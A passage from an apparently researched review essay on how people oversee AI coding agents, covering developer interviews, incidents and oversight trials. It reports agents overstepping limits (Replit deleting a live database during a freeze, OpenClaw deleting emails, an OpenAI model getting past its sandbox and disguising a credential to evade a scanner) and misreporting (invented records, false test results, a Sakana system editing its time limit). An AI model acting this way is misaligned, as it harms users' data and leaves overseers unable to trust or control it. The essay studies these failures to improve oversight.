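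Sakib and colleagues say the findings suggest that developers may have become less vigilant. But programmers were putting passwords in code long before agents existed, and agents generated all the pull requests, so the findings don't show what the same people would have missed without an agent.

It's also hard to know whether people were more careless than the agents without knowing how many of the changed lines each wrote. People leaked about eight times as many secrets per line as the agents if they wrote a fifth of those lines, but about half as many per line if they wrote four-fifths.

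A developer who reviews only the lines the agent wrote would miss most of the leaks. For example, she might paste an access key into a settings file so the agent can run its tests, forget the key is there, and then carefully review every file except that one.

### What developers say about controlling and planning

Interviews can reveal what usage records don't show, such as why someone accepted a plan. But people may describe what they think they ought to do instead of what they do, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

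Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers hadn't planned this, but developers at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The other five described similar experiences, but five people are too few to show that practice is the same elsewhere.

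The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms of oversight partly reflects their questions.

The first form, control beforehand, varied a lot. One developer called the file of basic instructions his most important asset and constantly improved it. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A third used the default settings and hadn't looked at the rest. Most steered their agents mainly through prompts, and several felt they had little control over what the agents did. They also lacked information, for example about what happened to customer data once it reached another company's model.

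Developers steered the agent more while planning. They drafted and argued over a plan with it, and broke the job into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent still didn't understand, one developer wrote the central few lines of code himself and let it do the rest. Another had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later. The back-and-forth over plans suggests that many of the plans Claude Code's users rejected were drafts they were still negotiating, rather than bad plans they had caught by reading carefully.

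Developers' main difficulty was knowing how much to tell the agent. In one developer's example, an agent asked for a route from X to Y with a break at T would build exactly that route, whereas a programmer would have seen the need for a setting that controls how long any stop lasts. An experienced colleague would also know without being told that code should be secure, fast and easy to maintain. Developers could spell all of this out for the agent, but they sometimes wondered whether explaining took more work than the agent saved.

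### What they say about watching and reviewing

The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never set out to read the reasoning text, and those who did mostly glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. One found that after half an hour to an hour, the agent began doing things he hadn't asked for. Correcting an agent partway through a run often failed, so another developer would stop the run, rewrite the prompt and start again.

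This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users interrupt because they are following the work. An interruption in Anthropic's records could come from someone who looks up, sees that the agent has been busy for ten minutes, and stops it. But these developers gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly, so they had little reason to watch. People with longer runs might behave differently, and Anthropic's data come from several months later.

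The developers talked most about reviewing the result, and how carefully they reviewed it depended on the job. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of the code. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" for a quick demonstration.

Reviewing was slow because the reviewers hadn't written the code and there was so much of it. They also had to review it again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault. For the web shop's developer, three rounds of review would turn a 5-minute check into a 15-minute one. Under the checking rule, checking would then save her time only if the agent's error rate were above 31 percent, instead of 10.4 percent.

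Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to make reviewing manageable. The first was to read the plan instead of the work, and the second was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is true, but such a guarantee is very hard to give. The web shop's invoice tests, for instance, don't cover payroll.

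Developers also skimmed the agent's edits. One read the names and inputs of the new functions and asked the agent about any that looked unnecessary. He also compared the edits with the agent's reasons for them, and took a match as a sign that the agent had done the right thing. But the edits and reasons can match and still both be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the job.

The most worrying shortcut was trusting the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Bainbridge's point about operators applies here, because the developer had no standard of his own for judging the code and could probably have caught only the more obvious errors.

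Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. The comparison helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two models trained on much the same public code may make the same ones.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. For small jobs, a quick look at the test results is a sensible check, because a missed error would waste only a few minutes. But developers who trust the agent because the subject is unfamiliar are saving effort where they know least about its error rate, and this could do a lot of damage if the code handles customer data.

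An earlier study of Anthropic's own engineers and researchers suggests that many people avoid this problem by choosing which tasks to hand over. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian news report from December 2025, says the study covered 132 employees and included 53 in-depth interviews. The employees felt they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude, mainly boring or easily checked tasks.

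Some also worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and check code. If they are right, *d* will fall even as the agent improves. Bainbridge feared the same would happen to plant operators. However, the study did not measure anyone's skill.

### Results without a method

Outside programming, a result that looks right may still be useless, because a scientist, for example, has to be able to defend how she got a result as well as the result itself. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. When a scientist reports that she removed outliers, colleagues can challenge her decision about which measurements were errors. An agent makes many such decisions while it works, and the finished chart may show none of them.

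The laboratory was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks such as running an analysis or drawing a graph. The team set the tasks, ran them under fixed conditions and examined the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work. Some results looked complete until the team found that the agent had taken a shortcut or had used misaligned data or a faulty reference.

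Passi and Singh call the distance between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They give an example from outside the laboratory, a system that Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results could have thought it had stayed within the limit.

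They argue that an overseer must know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour, and have the chance to step in before a failure spreads. The first three make the fourth possible, since a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Companies that give users such a button without the time or information to use it are mostly shifting the blame for failures onto them.

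The argument is persuasive, but the fieldwork is weaker evidence about ordinary scientific work. This team's whole job was to find agents' mistakes, and it could rerun tasks as often as it liked. A biologist with a paper to finish would probably check an agent's work less closely. The study also isn't fully independent of the interviews with developers, because Samir Passi is an author of both.

### Picturing agents as a team

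A system of several agents is harder to understand than a single agent. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who built or worked with tools that combine several agents. The developers pictured the agents as a team of specialists, with roles such as assistant and reviewer. Some described teams that did most of the work themselves, and others teams that a person controlled closely.

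The developers had seen errors pass from one agent to the next, and agents get stuck in unproductive loops with each other. Small error rates add up when agents work in sequence. If five agents each get their part right 95 percent of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes, the final result will be right only about 77 percent of the time. The overseer also has to find out which agent made the mistake, so the developers wanted to be able to trace what the agents passed to each other.

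Thinking of agents as a team helps people remember which agent has which sub-task, but it can give them false expectations. A human reviewer usually knows things that the person who wrote the code doesn't. An agent called "the reviewer" may be the same model that wrote the code, given different instructions, so it may miss the same errors. A developer who thinks of it as a second colleague will probably trust its approval too much.

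Naik and colleagues also tried to recruit developers outside Microsoft. They sent a follow-up survey to 18 people from online communities, but only one replied. Everyone they interviewed was therefore an early adopter at a company that was adopting these tools. Such people may understand the agents better than most users, or be more hopeful about them. Naik and colleagues asked the developers how they understood their tools, but didn't test whether they could predict what the agents would do. A developer could describe her team of agents in detail and still be surprised when the reviewer agent approves a faulty change.

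## Incidents in which people misjudged their automated partner

A developer who misunderstands her agent usually loses some time. But in a few cases, people who misjudged an automated partner lost data or died, and investigators, companies or the people involved published accounts of what happened. For each case, this section describes what the overseer believed, what the system did, what signs of trouble she could have seen, and what would have corrected her. She may have been wrong about the system's role, its aim, its permissions (what the software around it lets it do, regardless of what anyone has told it) or its progress (how the work is going).

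### A function the pilots hadn't heard of

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, a wrong reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

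The Lion Air pilots were flying by hand and apparently believed their instruments were faulty. Meanwhile, MCAS was moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, because a sensor wrongly showed the nose too high. The pilots raised the nose and MCAS lowered it again, more than 20 times. They had plenty of signs, including a stall warning that shook the control column and a wheel beside their seats that turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but they didn't know of any function that would explain them all.

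Another crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. They switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators found that this crew's written report didn't mention the continuous stall warning or that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

The Lion Air pilots were therefore wrong about the aircraft's role, since they didn't know that it shared control of the stabiliser. Telling them would have corrected this, though it might not have saved them. By the second accident, Boeing and the US regulator had issued instructions for switching off the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew did so, but at high speed they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand, and MCAS pushed the nose down again once the motor was back on.

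Boeing could have printed the rule that MCAS followed in a few lines of a manual. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. It did so again if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot's correction. No vendor could print such a rule for an AI partner whose behaviour is learned.

### The test driver in Tempe

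On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table combines two timelines from the board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

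| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classifies her variously as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
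| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Steers left |

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, and it relied on the driver to act during that second. The car didn't alert the driver when the delay began.

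We can only infer the driver's beliefs from her behaviour, which suggests she expected the car to manage without her. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such use.

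The NTSB ruled out the driver's knowledge of the system as a factor. She knew that her job was to watch the road, so her mistake was about how well the car was driving. The investigators attributed her distraction to automation complacency, which the car may have encouraged by warning her about some problems but not others. Nineteen minutes before the crash, it alerted her that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. It gave no alert when the software kept reclassifying an object ahead.

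She could only have learned of the danger in time by looking at the road. In a later test at the site, a police officer could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still prevent the crash.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for her to stop, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own safety system during automated driving. That system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically at 1.4 seconds. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

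Uber also misjudged the human driver. Its design depended on her paying attention, but the company rarely reviewed video from the camera pointed at her. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. After the crash, it brought back the second employee and installed a camera system that alerts drivers when they look away for several seconds.

### Instructions that didn't limit the agent

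In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to his posts as reported by Fortune (2025).

Lemkin believed the freeze would prevent changes, but it was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database. In a report collected by the AI Incident Database, he says he told the agent 11 times in capital letters not to make changes. Having to repeat the instruction that often was a sign that it wasn't limiting the agent.

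Lemkin may have had a stronger warning, but the accounts disagree about the order of events. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* describes the agent hiding bugs, inventing data and misreporting test results before it deleted the database. Huang (2026) writes in a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, that the agent invented 4,000 user records after the deletion to try to cover the damage. If TechSpot has the order right, Lemkin already had good reason to stop relying on the agent's reports, but the invented users couldn't have warned him if Huang is correct.

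Lemkin then also believed the agent's false claim that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data. He could have checked the claim without understanding the agent, because Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but would have led him to challenge what the agent told him afterwards.

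The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause, since models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development database can't delete live data, even if it ignores an instruction and its user trusts it too much.

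Seven months later, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

Yue expected the agent to wait for her approval because it had done so for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long session to give the model room to continue. She thought compaction had removed her instruction to wait, but she wasn't certain, because she had also tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive and may have missed one.

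The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success on it gave her almost no evidence about whether her instruction would survive compaction. She might have discovered the problem by testing on a full-sized copy of her inbox or by asking what happens to instructions when a session gets too long. The answer depends on the harness and could be documented.

Yue noticed the deletions and sent stop messages from her phone, but the agent continued until she ran to her computer and ended its processes. She had been wrong about its permissions and about her ability to stop it remotely. Both mistakes would have been harmless if the agent had been able to read emails but not delete them. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had saved her rule to its memory and that this wouldn't happen again. That was a poor safeguard, because the agent had just failed to follow the same rule when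 it was in her instructions.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working, reportedly for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes that caused this outage and another. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays the newspaper's claim, based on four sources, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

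Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said AI was not the cause. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions. That service shows customers what they are spending. The company said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and called the claim of a second outage "entirely false". In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro had deleted anything.

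These explanations are compatible, since the agent may have decided to make a change that a misconfigured role allowed. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, summarising the newspaper's report, adds that Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended and let it make the change without the usual approval from several people.

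If that is right, the engineer was probably wrong about the agent's permissions, though this is a guess because nobody has published the engineer's own account. Anyone who looked could have seen the access settings, and an AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

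Amazon also argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. That is true, but it doesn't show that an agent adds no risk. An engineer may have excessive permissions for years without causing harm because she has no reason to delete a live environment. An agent that tries unusual solutions is more likely to use whatever it has access to.

### A model that kept trying

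Some agents also look for ways around their limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, it worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. Under the challenge's rules, entrants were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted to GitHub.

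OpenAI doesn't say what its staff expected, but they had evidently relied on both the instruction and the sandbox. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox. This suggests that those models had also treated the step as part of the job, and had failed to post publicly because they were less persistent. Anyone who took the earlier models' record as evidence of obedience would have been wrong about the new model.

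The staff were clearly wrong about the model's permissions, since the sandbox didn't block what they thought it blocked. They may also have been wrong about the model's aim. It may have followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, but that doesn't explain why it spent an hour getting past a barrier. This run is better evidence of the model's aim than most, because finishing the work conflicted with respecting the limits, but it is only one run.

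In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem but that their solutions were private, and it tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner, and it openly described this purpose in both its comments to the user and its reasoning text. Those comments would have clearly alerted anyone who read them, but a person who leaves a model to work for hours is unlikely to be reading them.

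OpenAI withdrew access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, after finding that its models were worse at this. Such a monitor could have corrected a false belief while there was still time to act. Reviewing the GitHub post afterwards came too late. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

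### Authorising a task and authorising its operations

Huang argues that a gap between levels caused all of these agent failures except OpenAI's, which the essay doesn't discuss. People authorise a task in ordinary language, software permits or blocks single operations, and harm appears in the outcome. Every operation can look acceptable even when nobody wanted the outcome. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own model.

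The first part of the argument fits every agent case. Lemkin wanted an app, Yue wanted suggestions, and OpenAI wanted a better training method. None of them chose the operation that did the harm. We can test whether each step looked acceptable by asking whether the overseer would have refused the harmful step if someone had described it to her beforehand.

| Case | Mistaken belief | Harmful step | Would the overseer have refused it? |
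|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Permissions | Deleting the live database | Almost certainly |
| Yue's email | Permissions | Deleting emails without approval | Yes |
| Amazon, as the newspaper reported it | Permissions | Deleting a live environment | Probably |
| OpenAI, GitHub post | Permissions, perhaps aim | Getting past the sandbox and posting publicly | Yes |
| OpenAI, private solutions | Perhaps aim | Several steps that together got around the scanner | Perhaps not each one |

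Only the last case clearly supports the second part of the argument. Huang describes each step in the Replit case as plausible on its own and says none triggered a hard stop. But that may be because nobody had built one. Deleting a live database during a freeze was unacceptable on its own, and a reliable check on that operation would have prevented the loss.

Checking operations one at a time would be less useful if the harm came only from combining them. Suppose the web shop's agent copies some customer records into a test folder so that it can reproduce the rounding error. Later it connects an outside service that displays test results, then uploads the folder to that service. If the developer had forgotten what was in the folder, she might reasonably approve each step and still send her customers' data to another company. To catch this, she would have to remember the earlier step or check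 where the data ended up.

Asking a person to approve an operation may not be enough to stop it, even when it is plainly wrong. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Lemkin could have saved his database if he had been shown a prompt and had read it.

Huang also suggests that a person who can't formally specify the outcome has given the agent a licence rather than a task. That seems too strict for these cases. Yue's request was clear about what the agent must not do, as Huang acknowledges, and so was Lemkin's freeze. Their instructions failed because nothing enforced them. A more precise specification would help more in the case of the customer records, because the developer never said they must stay inside the company.

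### What case reports can't show

Case reports don't show how often people misjudge an automated partner, because most omit how many similar runs went well. The Tempe case is a partial exception, since Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, with one fatal crash. If every trip carried the same risk, a 95 percent confidence interval for that risk would run from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000. Even this wide range is probably too high, because investigators counted trips on that route only after someone had died there.

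For agents, even the number of incidents is uncertain. People publish striking failures, and companies decide which of their own to disclose. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a "small set" of situations and reported, without giving numbers, that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. It rated the cases they missed as low-severity. In one of these, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

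Public registers of incidents have the same problem, and they can also present a disputed claim as fact. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated register entry, mentions that Amazon blamed user error but classifies the case as an AI malfunction. Details can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. Yue's agent deleted hundreds of emails, but a speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said it had deleted her entire inbox.

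The reports are also a weak basis for deciding whether closer attention would have helped. Investigators could make a good estimate for Tempe because they had a second-by-second record and tested the visibility at the site, but they could not show that a person can stay attentive enough to prevent the crash through months of uneventful driving. The Lion Air pilots were fully occupied with the problem, and Yue saw her emails disappearing, so neither incident was caused by a failure to watch. Lemkin was in constant contact with his agent, but we don't know whether he had any chance to stop the deletion.

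We also look for warning signs already knowing the outcome. False test results seem an obvious warning after a database has been lost, but other users may have seen them too and finished their projects safely. Trouble that an overseer notices in time usually goes unreported. Few people outside the airline would have heard of the crew who landed a faulty 737 MAX safely if the aircraft hadn't crashed the next morning.

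## Trials and proposals for improving oversight

A locked database protects customer records even when nobody is watching the agent. Most other remedies depend on a person noticing something, and researchers have tested several of these in controlled trials. Under the checking rule, a remedy can help by raising *d*, the fraction of errors an overseer finds, or by lowering *c*, the cost of a check. A remedy that only makes the overseer more confident can do harm.

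### Explaining the answer, or answering first

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people judge an AI system's answers, as many researchers had hoped. It used three sets of decisions and a system about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations didn't add to this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI alone did better than the person or the pair, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores.

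*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports more hopeful results. Its experiments suggest that explanations can reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, depending on how much effort it takes to do the task and to check the explanation. The web shop's developer gains more from one sample invoice that she can add up on a calculator than from a page of prose about rounding that takes as long to verify as the code itself. In the earlier example, a 5-minute check was worthwhile once the agent's error rate passed 10.4 percent. If a good explanation cuts the check to one minute and she still finds 80 percent of errors, the threshold falls to 2.1 percent.

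Another approach is to make people think before they can agree with the AI. Designs that do this are called cognitive forcing functions, and one of them has people record their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly compared with simple explanations, but people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. The benefit also went disproportionately to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an employer who adopts such a tool may mainly help reviewers who were already careful.

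All three papers predate today's agents and cover recommendations that a person accepts or rejects. When an agent edits a dozen files, there is no single answer to commit to, but the developer could still write down which files she expects the fix to touch before she opens the diff. That would take about a minute and would make the payroll file stand out. This adaptation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

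### Practising with failures

People can learn more from seeing a system fail than from being warned that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other students.

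In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eight of the 10 students who had only heard the warning (80 percent) failed to notice in time, compared with 2 of the 11 who had already experienced misses (18 percent). The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce so large a difference (*p* ≈ 0.009, two-sided). When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the others failed to notice in time. The warned students had apparently learned from a single real failure what the others had learned in training.

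Practice with missed alarms didn't protect the students against wrong advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of them ordered the repair it suggested, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch for missed alarms. A developer who has practised on an agent that breaks tests may therefore be no better at spotting one that leaks a password.

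Better checking habits didn't always stop students from following the wrong diagnosis either. Students who caught the error had typically looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed the diagnosis. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it.

Students received the hour of training in addition to a four-hour session on finding faults by hand, and they took the test the same day. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect would last through months of the system working reliably, which is when an overseer would need it.

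### Taking part in the agent's work

Many developers revise an agent's plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this kind of involvement helps, with 248 people and six everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying by card. An agent wrote a plan for each task and carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the steps, some could do both and the rest neither. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended correctly.

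| Task | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan wrongly put two actions in one step | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Good plan, which the agent usually carried out well | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Good plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

People helped when they could change the part the agent had got wrong, and did harm when they edited a plan that was already good. People with both kinds of control scored two percentage points higher on average, but the differences in the averages weren't statistically significant. They also reported a heavier mental load, and took long enough that the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30.

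Editing the plans didn't make people better at judging them. On the three tasks with flawed plans, scores for how well people's trust matched the plan's quality ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 out of 1. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. Those tasks were also the riskiest of the six, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of a bad plan from that of high stakes. Even so, the result suggests that people who check the plan instead of the work may trust a flawed plan.

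The timing of a check matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people, which followed a study where people disliked confirming an agent's work only at the end. In the experiment, confirming the work at intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

Simple arithmetic shows why a check partway through can save time. Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes and has a 30 percent chance of making a mistake, at a random moment, that spoils everything after it. If the developer checks only at the end, a mistake wastes 30 minutes on average, or 9 minutes per job once she allows for the jobs that go well. With *k* evenly spaced checks of 2 minutes each, the last of them at the end, the average cost in minutes is

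2*k* + 9 ÷ *k*

She loses 11 minutes in total with one check, 8.5 with two, 9 with three and 13.5 with six, so she should check once in the middle and once at the end. This calculation assumes that she catches every mistake she looks at, which few people in these experiments managed.

### Making the record easier to check

An overseer who comes back after the run has to rely on the agent's record of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each on Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent uses a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent while running several tasks at once. They ended with a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order,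 the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held two.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 percent with a summary that cited evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. The tasks weren't balanced between the designs, so easier questions may account for some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst.

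The third study compared an improved version of the list with the ordinary record. Each person judged four answers with each design, half of them wrong. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With the new design, people who spotted a wrong answer did so faster (0.65), but those who accepted one were much more confident in it (0.85). Overall accuracy barely changed (0.18).

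This false confidence probably arose because the new design put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent classified as met, even when the agent was wrong. The researchers deliberately allowed these incorrect ticks because a real product would have the same problem. With only 24 wrong answers per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but it gives designers no reason to assume one.

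*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a more selective record. A separate monitor looks for consequential choices the agent didn't mention, such as an assumption it made when the instructions were incomplete, and points to evidence the user can check. At the web shop, the monitor would report the change to payroll and show the edited lines. The paper's benchmark, AgentMonBench, measures how well monitors find such choices, but not whether people make better decisions after reading the reports.

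Other tools record who contributed what. A coding agent can add its own name to the description of a change saved in Git, and an editor can log which lines the agent inserted and which the developer typed. People who consult such a log could correct some of their false memories about who wrote a line, but the log wouldn't show whose idea the line was.

None of these trials tested whether marking the AI's contributions helps people find errors. The closest evidence is from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose final design linked each requirement to the agent's steps but did little to improve accuracy. Labels could do harm if reviewers read only the lines marked as the agent's, since people introduced most of the leaked passwords that Sakib and colleagues found. A fair test would give reviewers the same code with and without labels, plant errors in both the human and the AI lines, and count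 how many of each they catch.

### Designing agents around the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that a better display isn't enough if working with agents erodes the skills people need to check them. They extend Bainbridge's argument with a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the company treats her approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the next version will, without anyone intending it, produce more summaries of that kind, which are harder to check properly. The loop is a hypothesis, but it fits a familiar pattern in which training rewards a measure that no longer reflects the goal.

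They propose giving the overseer's mental limits the same priority as the agent's abilities. Developers of agents would slow the overseer down at important moments, for example by asking her, before she approves a risky step, what evidence would change her mind. They would also group related changes so that she can judge them together. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop output targets that penalise careful review.

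Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. If an overseer misses them, her employer can give her a break or more training. But it takes many planted errors to measure one person's skill. If she catches 8 of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true detection rate is 44 to 97 percent, and if she catches 40 of 50, it is still 66 to 90 percent. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the code reaches customers.

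All this takes time, which people adopted agents to save. Suppose the developer does one job in ten by herself to stay in practice, and each of those takes an hour longer than it would with the agent. That adds 6 minutes to the average job, which is longer than the 5-minute check the practice is meant to improve. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike tools that slow them down. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy whatever their employer measures.

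Critics also say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but they write about declining skill more confidently than their evidence justifies. The evidence includes users' own reports and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, and neither measures how well anyone finds an agent's errors. Most of the proposed remedies come from other fields, and some are new, so employers can't know whether they are worth the time until they are tested with agents.

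### Planning for failure

Passi and Singh start with the organisation rather than how the overseer thinks. (Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent.) They regard failure as a normal part of using agents and think a user can't be the main safeguard against it. In one of their examples, five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Just reading it would take half an hour at 240 words a minute.

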